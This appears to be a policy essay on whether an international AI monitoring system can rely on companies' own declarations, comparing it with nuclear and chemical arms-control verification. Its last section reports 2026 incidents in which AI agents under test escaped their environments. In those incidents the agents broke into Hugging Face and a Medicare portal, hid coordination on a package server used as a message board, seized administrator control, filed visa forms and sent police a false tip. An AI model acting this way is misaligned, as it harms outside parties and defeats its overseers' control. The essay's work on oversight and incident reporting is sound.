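# Relying on AI Companies' Own Reports in an International Monitoring System

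## Why the data would come from companies and not from stations

An international monitoring system for artificial intelligence would give governments a shared account of who trains the most capable AI models, how much computing power the training takes, and what goes wrong. No treaty has set one up. People who propose one usually look to arms control, where international bodies have monitored uranium, chemical plants and test explosions for decades. The body that monitors nuclear tests collects data directly with instruments, while those that monitor nuclear material and chemicals start with a declaration, a statement of facts that a state or company must file, and then try to verify it.

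A monitoring system for AI would have to rely mostly on declarations, because the relevant facts are on the computers of the companies that train the models. A comparison with the nuclear test ban, which can be monitored largely without declarations, shows most clearly how much is lost by relying on them.

### The stations of the test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, forbids all nuclear explosions. The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO in Vienna, collects evidence through the International Monitoring System, a network of 337 planned facilities in 89 countries. In February 2026, 307 of them were certified and operating, according to the CTBTO (2026).

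According to the overview in the CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*, the full network will consist of 321 stations and 16 laboratories. 170 seismic stations record shock waves in the ground, 11 hydroacoustic stations pick up sound in the oceans, and 60 infrasound stations register waves in the air too low for humans to hear. Another 80 stations sample the atmosphere for radionuclides, the radioactive particles and gases that a nuclear explosion gives off, and the laboratories help identify what these stations collect. The first three technologies can show that something exploded and where, but only the radionuclide stations can prove that the explosion was nuclear.

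Under the treaty text (CTBTO, 2023), the host states own and operate the stations, while the CTBTO's Technical Secretariat has authority over the network. Several safeguards make it harder for a state to doctor the output of a station on its own soil. Every station has to meet common technical manuals, and the host must let the secretariat in to check the equipment. Each station digitally signs its data, and the equipment enclosures have tamper detectors. The 50 primary seismic stations transmit continuously to the International Data Centre in Vienna, and the 120 auxiliary ones send data on request. The centre then makes all raw and processed data available to every member state. A dishonest host would gain little by silencing its own station, because a large explosion also shakes stations in many other countries.

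North Korea never signed the treaty and has no obligation to give the CTBTO data, but the network detected all six of the country's declared tests. During the first test, in October 2006, only 60 per cent of the network was working and the explosion was small, yet more than 20 seismic stations recorded it. Two weeks later a station in Yellowknife, Canada, 7,500 kilometres away, found traces of the radioactive gas xenon-133, according to the CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*. In February 2013 member states had data on the third test before North Korea announced it.

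Even North Korea's largest test, on 3 September 2017, left the evidence incomplete. According to the CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017), 36 seismic stations contributed to the first automatic detection, and member states had a first automatic analysis about an hour later. Analysts concluded that the event was consistent with a man-made explosion, but no station found radioactivity from it. The CTBTO does not classify an explosion as nuclear without radioactivity, and the treaty leaves that judgment to the member states in any case. Few can have doubted that the explosion was nuclear, since North Korea had announced the test and the blast was so large. In *Large nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017* (2017), the Norwegian seismological observatory NORSAR estimated its yield from its own recordings at 120 kilotons, eight times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

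Small explosions are harder to identify. The network can identify tests from about 500 tonnes of TNT upwards, which the CTBTO (2026) equates to roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima yield. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The CTBTO had recorded two very small seismic events at that time, 12 seconds apart, but its head, Robert Floyd, said that the data alone could not establish their cause. Inspectors on the ground might be able to, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force, and it still lacks nine of the ratifications it needs.

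Even this regime uses declarations. The CTBTO's *Overview of the verification regime* explains that member states voluntarily report chemical explosions of 300 tonnes or more so that a large mining blast isn't mistaken for a nuclear explosion. These reports help analysts interpret a signal they would have received anyway.

### What a training run leaves behind

Training an AI model also leaves large physical traces. A training run, the computation that produces or substantially changes a model, can keep thousands of specialised chips busy for weeks or months. Someone has to buy, house, power and cool those chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief by a panel of independent scientists, bases much of its case for monitoring computing power on how visible these traces are. Big data centres are easier to monitor than data or algorithms, and a single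 manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

These traces measure only capacity. If a data centre draws 100 megawatts for three months, its operator may have trained one very large model, ten smaller ones, or none, using the chips instead to answer customers' questions with existing models. The pattern of the load may give hints, but the total electricity use could be the same in all three cases. The board also considered chip-level power meters that detect tampering and monitors for the traffic between chips, but conceded that even these cannot verify internal information about the computation.

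Failures leave even less evidence outside the company. If a model gets around a restriction during a test, or a user gets it to write malicious code, the meter may show nothing unusual. The evidence is in the developer's logs, if the developer kept them, and it will be found only if someone checks.

What regulators can most easily put a number on is training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single sum or multiplication on numbers with a fractional part. There are two ways to count. The first starts from the model:

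training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text that the developer feeds it. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. Each token costs about two operations per parameter (one multiplication, one addition) on the way forward through the model, and about four more on the way back, when the training program works out how to adjust each parameter. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

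6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The second way starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that they reach in practice. It falls well short of 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Suppose, to use invented but realistic numbers, that 16,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second each run at 40 per cent utilisation. Together they perform 6.4 × 10^18 operations per second and would need about 69 days to reach the Llama total. At 20 per cent utilisation they would do half as much in that time, but the chip order would be the same.

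An outsider can learn something about the number of chips from sales, and their peak speed from the manufacturer's specifications. Only the developer knows the chips' utilisation and running time, or the number of parameters and tokens, unless it publishes them. The Llama calculation is possible only because Meta published the inputs. A company could declare all these figures to its national authority, the government body that would collect declarations in one country. The authority could then check whether the hardware figures give the same result as the parameters and tokens. This would catch careless errors, but not a developer who invented a consistent set of numbers or never mentioned the run.

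### Correctness and completeness

Nuclear inspectors have long had terms for these two problems. A declaration is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing it should include. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. It claims "both the right and the obligation" to verify correctness and completeness under its comprehensive safeguards agreements, which cover all of a state's peaceful nuclear activities (IAEA, 2013). Its training slides link correctness to assurance that nobody has diverted declared material, and completeness to assurance that there is no undeclared material.

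Checking correctness is laborious but straightforward in principle. The state's first report tells the inspectors where to go, and they go there and measure. For completeness they have no such list, and the IAEA has acknowledged in its Bulletin that the problem cannot be dealt with effectively unless the state itself cooperates closely. (For two decades the agency concentrated in practice on declared material, until it uncovered a hidden weapons programme in Iraq in 1991.)

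In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol, a supplement that gives the IAEA more information and access to more places. For 75 of them, the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For 61, it could vouch only for the declared material because it was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed. Those evaluations were unfinished even though the agency has half a century of practice under these agreements, its own inspectors, and a substance that instruments can detect.

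The IAEA can check several sources against each other. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes three streams: what the state reports, what the agency gathers itself, mostly through inspections, and everything else, from trade journals to tips from other governments. The paper then rates how feasible it would be to apply the agency's tools to AI. A public database of news, patents and shipping records rates high, since researchers could build one without anyone's consent. Voluntary reporting by developers rates medium. An itemised inventory of all the hardware in a data centre, the tool closest to a real nuclear declaration, rates low because it needs a central body with the power to demand it. The ratings are one author's judgment, but their order is plausible. It is a problem for anyone designing a system, because the sources that are easy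 to set up depend on what companies choose to reveal.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer model in that it reaches deep into private industry. Under national law, chemical companies report certain substances and plants to a national authority, which passes the declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW then sends inspectors. An AI regime would probably need the same chain. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) argues that the comparison is limited because sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. The contrast is less sharp than this example suggests, since the convention also covers chemicals with ordinary uses, such as thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both ink and mustard gas. But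 an inspector can test a sample for thiodiglycol, and no comparable test shows what a rack of chips was computing months earlier.

### What could stand beside the declarations

The UN board notes in its brief that rules in the European Union, the United States and China already include some self-reporting, but it says this does not remove the need for outside oversight and verification. The board lists several things that outsiders could verify now or soon, including the amount of computing power and how a developer divides it between training and use, the location of the chips, the origin of training data, and compliance with safety procedures. Verification would rely on human auditors, software records that are hard to falsify, mechanisms in the hardware, and protection for employees who speak up. Most of this requires the developer to give outsiders access or an insider to disclose information.

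Hardware that attests to its own activity would reduce that dependence, but the board acknowledges that its feasibility is uncertain. Expert estimates range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to outright impossibility. Since any sophisticated on-chip solution would take some years to spread, the board suggests beginning with cryptographic audit trails, self-reporting or both. The same brief calls self-reporting insufficient, but the two positions are consistent as long as the first step does not become the whole system.

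The closest proposal to AI "stations" came in June 2026 from the Uppsala group around Andersson Sundén. The group examined a database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties and found that international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. They propose a new organisation that would involve industry as the OPCW does and draw on the CTBTO's architecture. Its first layer would be a Global AI Monitoring Network that runs continuously on power-grid data, semiconductor export data, cloud usage patterns, and voluntary telemetry, which is data that companies agree to transmit from measurements of their own systems. Inspections would back up the network, and an anomaly in the computing data could trigger one automatically, so no government would first have to accuse another.

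The automatic trigger is a good idea, given that states have been reluctant to demand inspections of a country with a powerful patron. But the network's data would come from different kinds of sources than the CTBTO's. Grid operators, chip exporters and cloud companies collect data for their own purposes, and voluntary telemetry is a form of company reporting, which a developer with something to hide could decline to send. The first three sources would not normally register an incident. Their data relate to the size of training runs, and could be valuable for checking a company's declaration against data it does not control. Someone would still have to decide what counts as an anomaly. A data centre running at full power for three months would be a reason to send inspectors if its operator had declared nothing, but not if it had declared a training run of that size.

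## What companies would declare, and why they might leave things out

An AI monitoring system would need companies to declare their computing capacity, the training runs they have carried out, and any incidents. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke through a control, though the exact definition varies by law. Outsiders can check capacity fairly well and training runs partly, but they can hardly check incidents at all.

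Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, would make organisations that own or use AI chips by the thousand declare both the chips and what they do with them. This would include compute providers, the companies that rent out computing power. For incidents, the nearest models are the reporting rules in California and the European Union. Combining these sources with a few fields that an authority would need for checking gives roughly this list:

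| | Computing capacity | Training runs | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields | Number and type of chips; location; owner and operator; purchases, sales and transfers | Start and end; chips used and for how long; training compute and counting method; parameters; amount of data; energy; test results | Dates of start, detection and end; model involved; what happened; harm and who suffered it; likely cause; corrective action |
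| Who inside has the true figure | Purchasing and data-centre staff | The training team, from its logs | Security and safety staff, if they noticed |
| Second copy outside | Chip makers, sellers, customs, compute providers | A compute provider's billing records, if the company rented the chips | Victims, customers or the press, if the effects reached them |
| Ease of checking | Highest: inspectors can count chips | Medium: outsiders can estimate the size of a run but rarely its content | Lowest: often no outside record exists |

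### What each declaration contains

Chips are physical goods with a narrow supply chain. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking them through it instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Inspectors could count the chips at a declared site and install cameras to check that none leave. Companies also risk less by declaring how much computing capacity they have than by declaring how they use it. Baker and colleagues point out that a list of data centres is of little direct use to a rival, whereas model weights, the trained values of a model's parameters, are a company's core property. The main weaknesses are smuggled chips and training spread over many smaller sites, and the latter makes it risky to exempt small data centres.

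The EU already has a detailed list of fields for training runs in its *Model Documentation Form*. The form is part of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers enter the number of parameters, the amount of data, the training time in calendar days and chip-days, the energy used, and the training compute to two significant figures. An authority could check some of these entries against each other. For example, a developer that declared the form's sample values of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP and 600,000 chip-days would be claiming that each chip averaged about 4.6 × 10^14 operations per second, which the authority could compare with the manufacturer's stated peak speed for the chip.

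The form has gaps, though. The company keeps it and gives the details to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, only on request. Until the EU sets a method for counting operations, each developer describes its own method. A developer may enter "N/A" for energy use if it can't make an estimate because a compute provider hasn't supplied critical data. The form has fields for a model's release date and distribution channels, but none for a run that failed or a model that stayed in-house.

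*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on tamper-resistant devices that would record what chips do, describes a useful test of whether a company's declarations are complete. A verifier could try to match every publicly available model to a declared run, and a model without a match would reveal an omission. The test can't find models that the company never released.

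Incident reports can be very short. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires "frontier developers", defined as companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories to the EU Code must also describe the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the corrective action and the root cause. A longer report helps an authority learn from the incident, but most of the entries still come from the company's own logs.

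Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose that developers also report near misses, which are events that could have become incidents but did not. Near misses are the hardest to check because they have no victims who might complain.

### Four causes of a missing report

Under-reporting means leaving out, understating or delaying something that a company should declare, whether on purpose or because nobody noticed it. At first, the authority can't tell deliberate under-reporting from accidental, since no report arrives in either case. But a fine that would deter a dishonest manager does little to stop engineers from missing an alert.

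Concealment is the simplest case. Managers know that an event happened and that they must report it, but decide not to. To change that decision, an authority has to make discovery more likely, attach more serious consequences to it, or reduce the downsides of honest reporting.

A company can leave an incident out without lying, by reading the rule in its own favour. The California Legislature's definition covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Catastrophic here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. If a model switched off its own monitoring for an hour and nothing happened, a company lawyer could argue in good faith that this did not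 materially raise a risk of that size, and the state would never learn that the question had come up.

The EU's AI Act leaves less to dispute in such a case. Its definition of a serious incident depends mainly on harm that has occurred and does not include near misses, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). Clearer wording and worked examples would reduce the room for interpretation. An authority could also require companies to log events they decide not to report, and then inspect a sample.

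Companies probably often fail to notice incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. That figure covers only incidents that someone eventually noticed. The signs of an incident may also be spread across several companies, such as the developer, its compute provider and the maker of an app that uses the model, so that none of them sees everything. A duty to monitor, keep logs and listen to outsiders helps. The EU Code requires signatories to follow media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and third parties a way to report.

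Harsher penalties could make this problem worse. Kolt and colleagues warn that requiring developers to disclose the results of safety tests may deter some from testing rigorously. California's duty to report begins when the developer discovers an incident, so a company can reduce the number of incidents it must report by looking for them less carefully.

The California deadline also shows why delay is hard to police. A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. (An analysis of the bill for the California Assembly described the deadline as 15 days from the incident itself.) Only the company knows when it discovered something, and an engineer may see an odd log entry three weeks before a manager calls it an incident.

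Staged reporting removes a company's excuse for waiting until it knows the cause. Under the EU Code, a first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Updates follow every four weeks, and the final report is due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident. The European Commission's template has separate fields for the start, end and detection of an incident, although Sidhu and colleagues note that it does not formally define them. The Commission has also said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary. That should help with companies that hold reports back until their lawyers have reviewed them.

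### When an omission pays

For deliberate omissions, a simple condition from the economics of deterrence is a good starting point. A company gains by omitting something if

G > p(F + R)

G is the company's gain from the omission, p the chance of detection, F the fine, and R its other losses if caught, such as cancelled contracts and lawsuits.

In a hypothetical case, a company gains $50 million by leaving out a training run, and the only consequence of discovery is a $1 million fine. Even if detection is certain, the company comes out $49 million ahead, so no detection rate would deter it. If discovery also caused $499 million in other losses, the total loss would be $500 million, and the company would expect to lose money by omitting the run whenever the chance of detection was above 10 per cent. The fine has little effect on this threshold, since doubling it to $2 million would lower the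 threshold only to 9.98 per cent.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a data-protection law with fines in Indian rupees. In its illustrative example, compliance costs a company 100 million rupees a year, while a violation exposes it to a fine of 2.5 billion and a reputational loss of 1 billion. Compliance pays once the joint probability of a breach and a sanction exceeds 2.9 per cent. The paper concludes that the regulator's ability to detect violations matters more than the size of the fine. That is reasonable when the fine is 25 times the cost of complying, but when it is a fiftieth of the gain, as in the AI example, better detection achieves little unless discovery brings other losses.

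The break-even detection rate also depends on whether the company keeps the gain after discovery. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) models misreporting in which the company loses it. Leaving aside the cost of preparing reports, the break-even rate then becomes G / (G + F + R). With the $1 million fine alone, that is 98 per cent, so near-certain detection would now deter misreporting. With total losses of $500 million, it is about 9 per cent. An authority could take back some gains, for instance by stopping the sale of a model, but not the three months the company had already spent ahead of its rivals.

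AI companies could gain by leaving things out of their declarations. A declaration may lead to questions that delay a launch. It may also expose trade secrets, since a training run's parameters, data and compute together reveal part of how the model was made. An incident report can become evidence in a lawsuit or lower the share price, so a company could benefit even from delaying the report until after a sale of shares. A company may also want to hide how far ahead it is from rivals or foreign states. Kolt and colleagues list intellectual property, reputation and liability among the obstacles to reporting, along with the fear that competitors won't take part.

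A company can gain from leaving things out even when it has no secret to protect. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026), a paper on anti-money-laundering reports, finds that institutions have an incentive to under-report because the one that reports bears the cost of the investigations that follow, while all of them share the benefit of better detection. An AI company that reports a newly found weakness is in much the same position if its rivals can fix their own models without reporting anything.

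Keeping reports confidential reduces what companies gain by leaving things out. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that some reporting systems in other fields allow anonymous or confidential reports to encourage reporting. Anonymity would offer little protection in an industry with so few frontier developers. Confidentiality also makes errors harder to catch, because customers and researchers cannot point out mistakes in reports they have never seen.

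The condition's biggest simplification is that it treats the company as one person who knows p. A large training run involves many employees, and any of them might talk. If 50 people know about an omission and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it (invented numbers again), the chance that at least one does is about 39 per cent. The independence assumption is generous, though, because colleagues share loyalties and often own stock in the company. Baker and colleagues similarly call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear, because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) is meant to help governments design an office that would investigate whistleblowers' tips and offer informants money or protection.

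The condition also leaves out repeated dealings. A company that files a false declaration one year has to keep each later year's declaration consistent with it, and if the authority finds the omission, it will doubt everything else the company has filed. The condition also depends on everyone knowing what the rule requires. If the rule is vague, a company may expect to escape the fine even after discovery, which makes reading the rule in its own favor more attractive than outright concealment.

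### Reasons to report

Companies also have reasons to be open. Business customers want to know about failures that could affect them, and a regulator who has found a company reliable may be less likely to assume the worst when something goes wrong. A company that already bears the cost of reporting also has an interest in requiring its rivals to report. Some companies will therefore not resist a reporting duty, though their declarations may still be false.

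Governments can strengthen these incentives. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection or regulatory credit for firms that disclose near misses. Kolt and colleagues propose that only developers who contribute safety information should receive it from the others. They also suggest a kind of bond that developers pay in advance and get back in instalments as long as they take part in good faith. Credits and bonds work only if someone can distinguish good-faith reports from ones that are merely well written, so they can complement outside checks but not replace them.

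Companies may also report too much. If companies can be fined for omissions but not for pointless reports, a cautious company will report every harmless glitch. Sidhu and colleagues note that a wider reporting duty may burden the authorities, particularly if staff have to review reports by hand, but also that harms which look trivial one by one can be severe in aggregate. A dishonest company could hide a serious incident by filing it among two hundred trivial ones. An authority would therefore need a severity rating on every report, and would have to check some of the low ratings. It should also be slow to conclude that a company is unsafe because it files many reports, since it may have better monitoring than its competitors.

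### When the home state shares the wish to conceal

All of this assumes that the national authority wants the truth. A government may prefer to hide how advanced its companies are, or it may use their models for military or intelligence work. It then controls much of the deterrence condition, because it can lower p by not investigating, set F to zero by not prosecuting, and reward the company's silence with contracts. An international body that gets its data through that government would receive a declaration that both the company and the authority know is incomplete.

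Domestic laws can leave gaps in what companies declare, even when no one intends to deceive. California's legal definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, and the state allows developers to redact published documents for national security reasons. Most governments would insist on similar exceptions in a treaty.

Scher and Thiergart start from the hard case, in which states with ample resources try to evade an agreement. An international body that uncovered an undeclared run would have to work out whether the company had acted alone. Baker and colleagues suggest using reporting duties for this. A compute provider or host government can reasonably be expected to notice a violation on its own premises or territory before international inspectors do, so its failure to report could indicate complicity. The inference is weak if the national authority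 is merely understaffed, and it can only be made after someone else finds the violation. The approach does, however, give an honest government a reason to come forward early.

If a government protects a company that leaves something out of its reports, evidence of the omission would have to come from a source outside that government's control. Foreign chip makers' sales records could still reveal undeclared capacity, and other countries' intelligence services might learn of a large training run. But the only source for an incident inside the company may be an employee, who would need protection from both the state and the employer.

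## How the AI incidents of 2026 came to light

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The models were running as agents, meaning they carried out tasks on their own with tools such as a browser or a command line. For a few of these incidents, both the developer and the victim have published dates, so outsiders can reconstruct who knew what and when.

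Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that such a case has at least three separate timelines. The most important intervals for a monitoring system are from the event to its detection by the developer, from detection to a warning to the victim or a government, and from that warning to publication. A company can be quick in one interval and slow in another. In the table, the figures in brackets give the time since the date in the previous column, and a dash marks a date that the sources cited below do not give.

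| Incident (developer) | Noticed first by | Event | Developer recognised it | Victim or government told | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in (OpenAI) | Victim | 11–13 July | 20 July (9 days) | 20 July (same day; the victim already knew of the attack) | 16 July from the victim; 21 July from OpenAI (1 day) |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Developer | 19 June | By 12 August (up to 54 days) | 10 September (at least 29 days) | 24 September (14 days) |
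| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | Developer | July | Late September (2 to 3 months) | Early October (1 to 2 weeks) | October (days) |
| Visa forms (Anthropic) | Probably developer | May and August | – | – | October |
| Three breached organisations (Anthropic) | – | From April | – | – | 30 July |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | Unclear | – | – | European Commission told, date withheld | 4 September, from outside researchers |

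### The attack that Hugging Face noticed first

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and got into Hugging Face's production systems. They entered on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that the company's own automated monitoring flagged the intrusion and that the company had told the police. Hugging Face could tell that an AI system had carried out the attack, but it did not know which model it was or whose.

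OpenAI took another four days to work out that the agents were its own. Its staff had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data, according to OpenAI's August technical report. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the date as 16 July, possibly because of time zones.) On 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alert about a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's internal systems. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files, and the next day they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its investigators had found an OpenAI server name and the same outside account that the agents had used. OpenAI published its first statement on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

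An authority with only the victim's report would have known that an attack had happened, but not which developer to ask about it. The two companies made the connection through passwords, an account and a server name. The short description that California requires in an incident report would probably not have included any of these.

OpenAI had also missed earlier chances. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports this, and the technical report gives the details. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using a software package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the server crashed, responders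 found that agents had taken administrator control of it, and the responders took it offline. But the incident-response leaders did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet.

It is therefore hard to say when OpenAI detected the problem. A 15-day deadline like California's would have run out on 12 July if counted from the June alert, on 20 July if counted from the discovery after the crash, and on 4 August if counted from when OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face. The events before 11 July were at least near misses, involving the same server and the same kind of test, though a company lawyer could fairly argue that there was not yet a Hugging Face incident to discover. An incident form should include both the date of the first alert and the date the company understood it. A long gap between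 the two means that the company had working alarms but misread them, which calls for a remedy other than more alarms.

Hugging Face also published a full account sooner than OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted the two companies' accounts on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI published its technical report. Dubach's summary of the Hugging Face timeline puts the agents' first known command with full administrator rights on an outside machine at 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI's timeline puts the first confirmed access of this kind, on a machine at the cloud company Modal, at 11:34. If both entries refer to the same machine, OpenAI's time is seven and a half hours too late. The difference hardly matters here, but outsiders could find it only by comparing OpenAI's report with another account.

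### Incidents that developers found months later

OpenAI was the first to notice the Medicare breach, but it noticed late. It had asked an internal agent to research medical spending, and the agent hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November to show day by day how news of the breach spread.

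The break-in to the Medicare portal happened early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company began this review because of the Hugging Face attack, and without that attack the Medicare case might never have been discovered. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff read the email the following afternoon. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public at a press conference in New York on 24 September, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported.

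Albanese complained about the delay, which headlines put at 84 days (Tom's Hardware, *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*). That figure combines the American date of the break-in, 18 June, with the Australian date of the email. Using either country's dates for both gives 83 days. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI knew about the break-in, and at least 29 passed afterwards. The second delay is harder to excuse because OpenAI could have sent a provisional warning on the day it found the case. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, more or less conceded this at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, saying the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

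The government was mostly responsible for the two weeks between the email and the announcement. On 18 September a member of the minister's staff asked whether OpenAI was going to publish the case, and the security chief of Services Australia planned to seek an agreement that OpenAI would publish nothing without mutual consent. On 16 September OpenAI had released a framework for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that a model's developer did not intend, along with six reports that did not include the Medicare case. Tom's Hardware explains that OpenAI puts cases that affect third parties on a "Slow Track". This is reasonable because publishing a weakness before the victim has fixed it invites others to exploit it. But it also means that even if all six reports were correct, readers had no way of telling that the list was incomplete.

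Services Australia learned of the break-in to the ageing Medicare portal from the developer, and nothing in the published timeline suggests that the agency had already noticed it. An incident that reaches an outside organisation should leave a second record there, but the record is of little use if nobody looks at it. Hugging Face, by contrast, had automated monitoring and noticed its incident within days.

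The Philadelphia police probably had even less evidence to work from. In July an Anthropic model sent them a false tip, and a police department has no obvious way of knowing that a tip came from an AI model. Anthropic detected the incident in late September and told the department in early October. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months, nearly all of which passed before Anthropic detected the incident.

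Hoefer also describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice version of a US government form but could not load it. The model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Anthropic later reported this to the government, and the department processed none of the applications. The repetition in August suggests that Anthropic had not noticed the May applications, or at least had not fixed the cause.

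Far fewer dates are available for the breaches of three organisations by Anthropic's models. Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July, and they went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta made its own disclosure on 5 August. Axios notes that both companies came forward in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The attack may have led them to search their records and find cases they had missed, or they may have already known and felt they could no longer keep quiet. Better monitoring would help in the first case, and stronger reporting duties would help in the second. An authority would need the companies' internal detection dates to tell which explanation is right.

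Developers can notice problems early when their own staff are using the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company saw new kinds of failure during limited internal use of a model for long tasks and paused access to it. OpenAI published this on 20 July, the same day it traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents. Those agents came from automated tests that launched tens of thousands of them at a time, more than staff could have watched.

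### What outsiders brought to light

On 4 September the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, reported about 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the edit history, and OpenAI acknowledged a day later that it had not disclosed the episode publicly.

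OpenAI had told one authority, though. On 7 September, the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki, but it would not say when (Fortune, 2026). If the report arrived before the researchers published, the EU's system worked as intended, but out of public view. Otherwise, the researchers may have prompted the report. The Commission could settle the question by publishing the date it received the report.

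Two days later Fortune (2026) reported that the same researchers had found more websites where agents "seemingly built by OpenAI" had taken unauthorised actions. The word "seemingly" is appropriate because agents leave public traces but do not reliably identify their developer. The researchers' method also works only on open websites, so it would have found nothing in a private network. Pat Ryan, a member of the US Congress, said that he and a colleague had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask about similar cases, and that OpenAI had refused to answer.

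Government evaluators also made some recent incidents public, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. One of them, the UK's AI Security Institute, published an incident report about unsanctioned behaviour by agents during its own cyber tests. Such evaluators can examine their own logs without the developer's permission, but they see only the models and situations they test. The press also mattered in at least one case. Google did not confirm a May incident involving its Gemini model until September, after a press report.

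### What METR could and could not see

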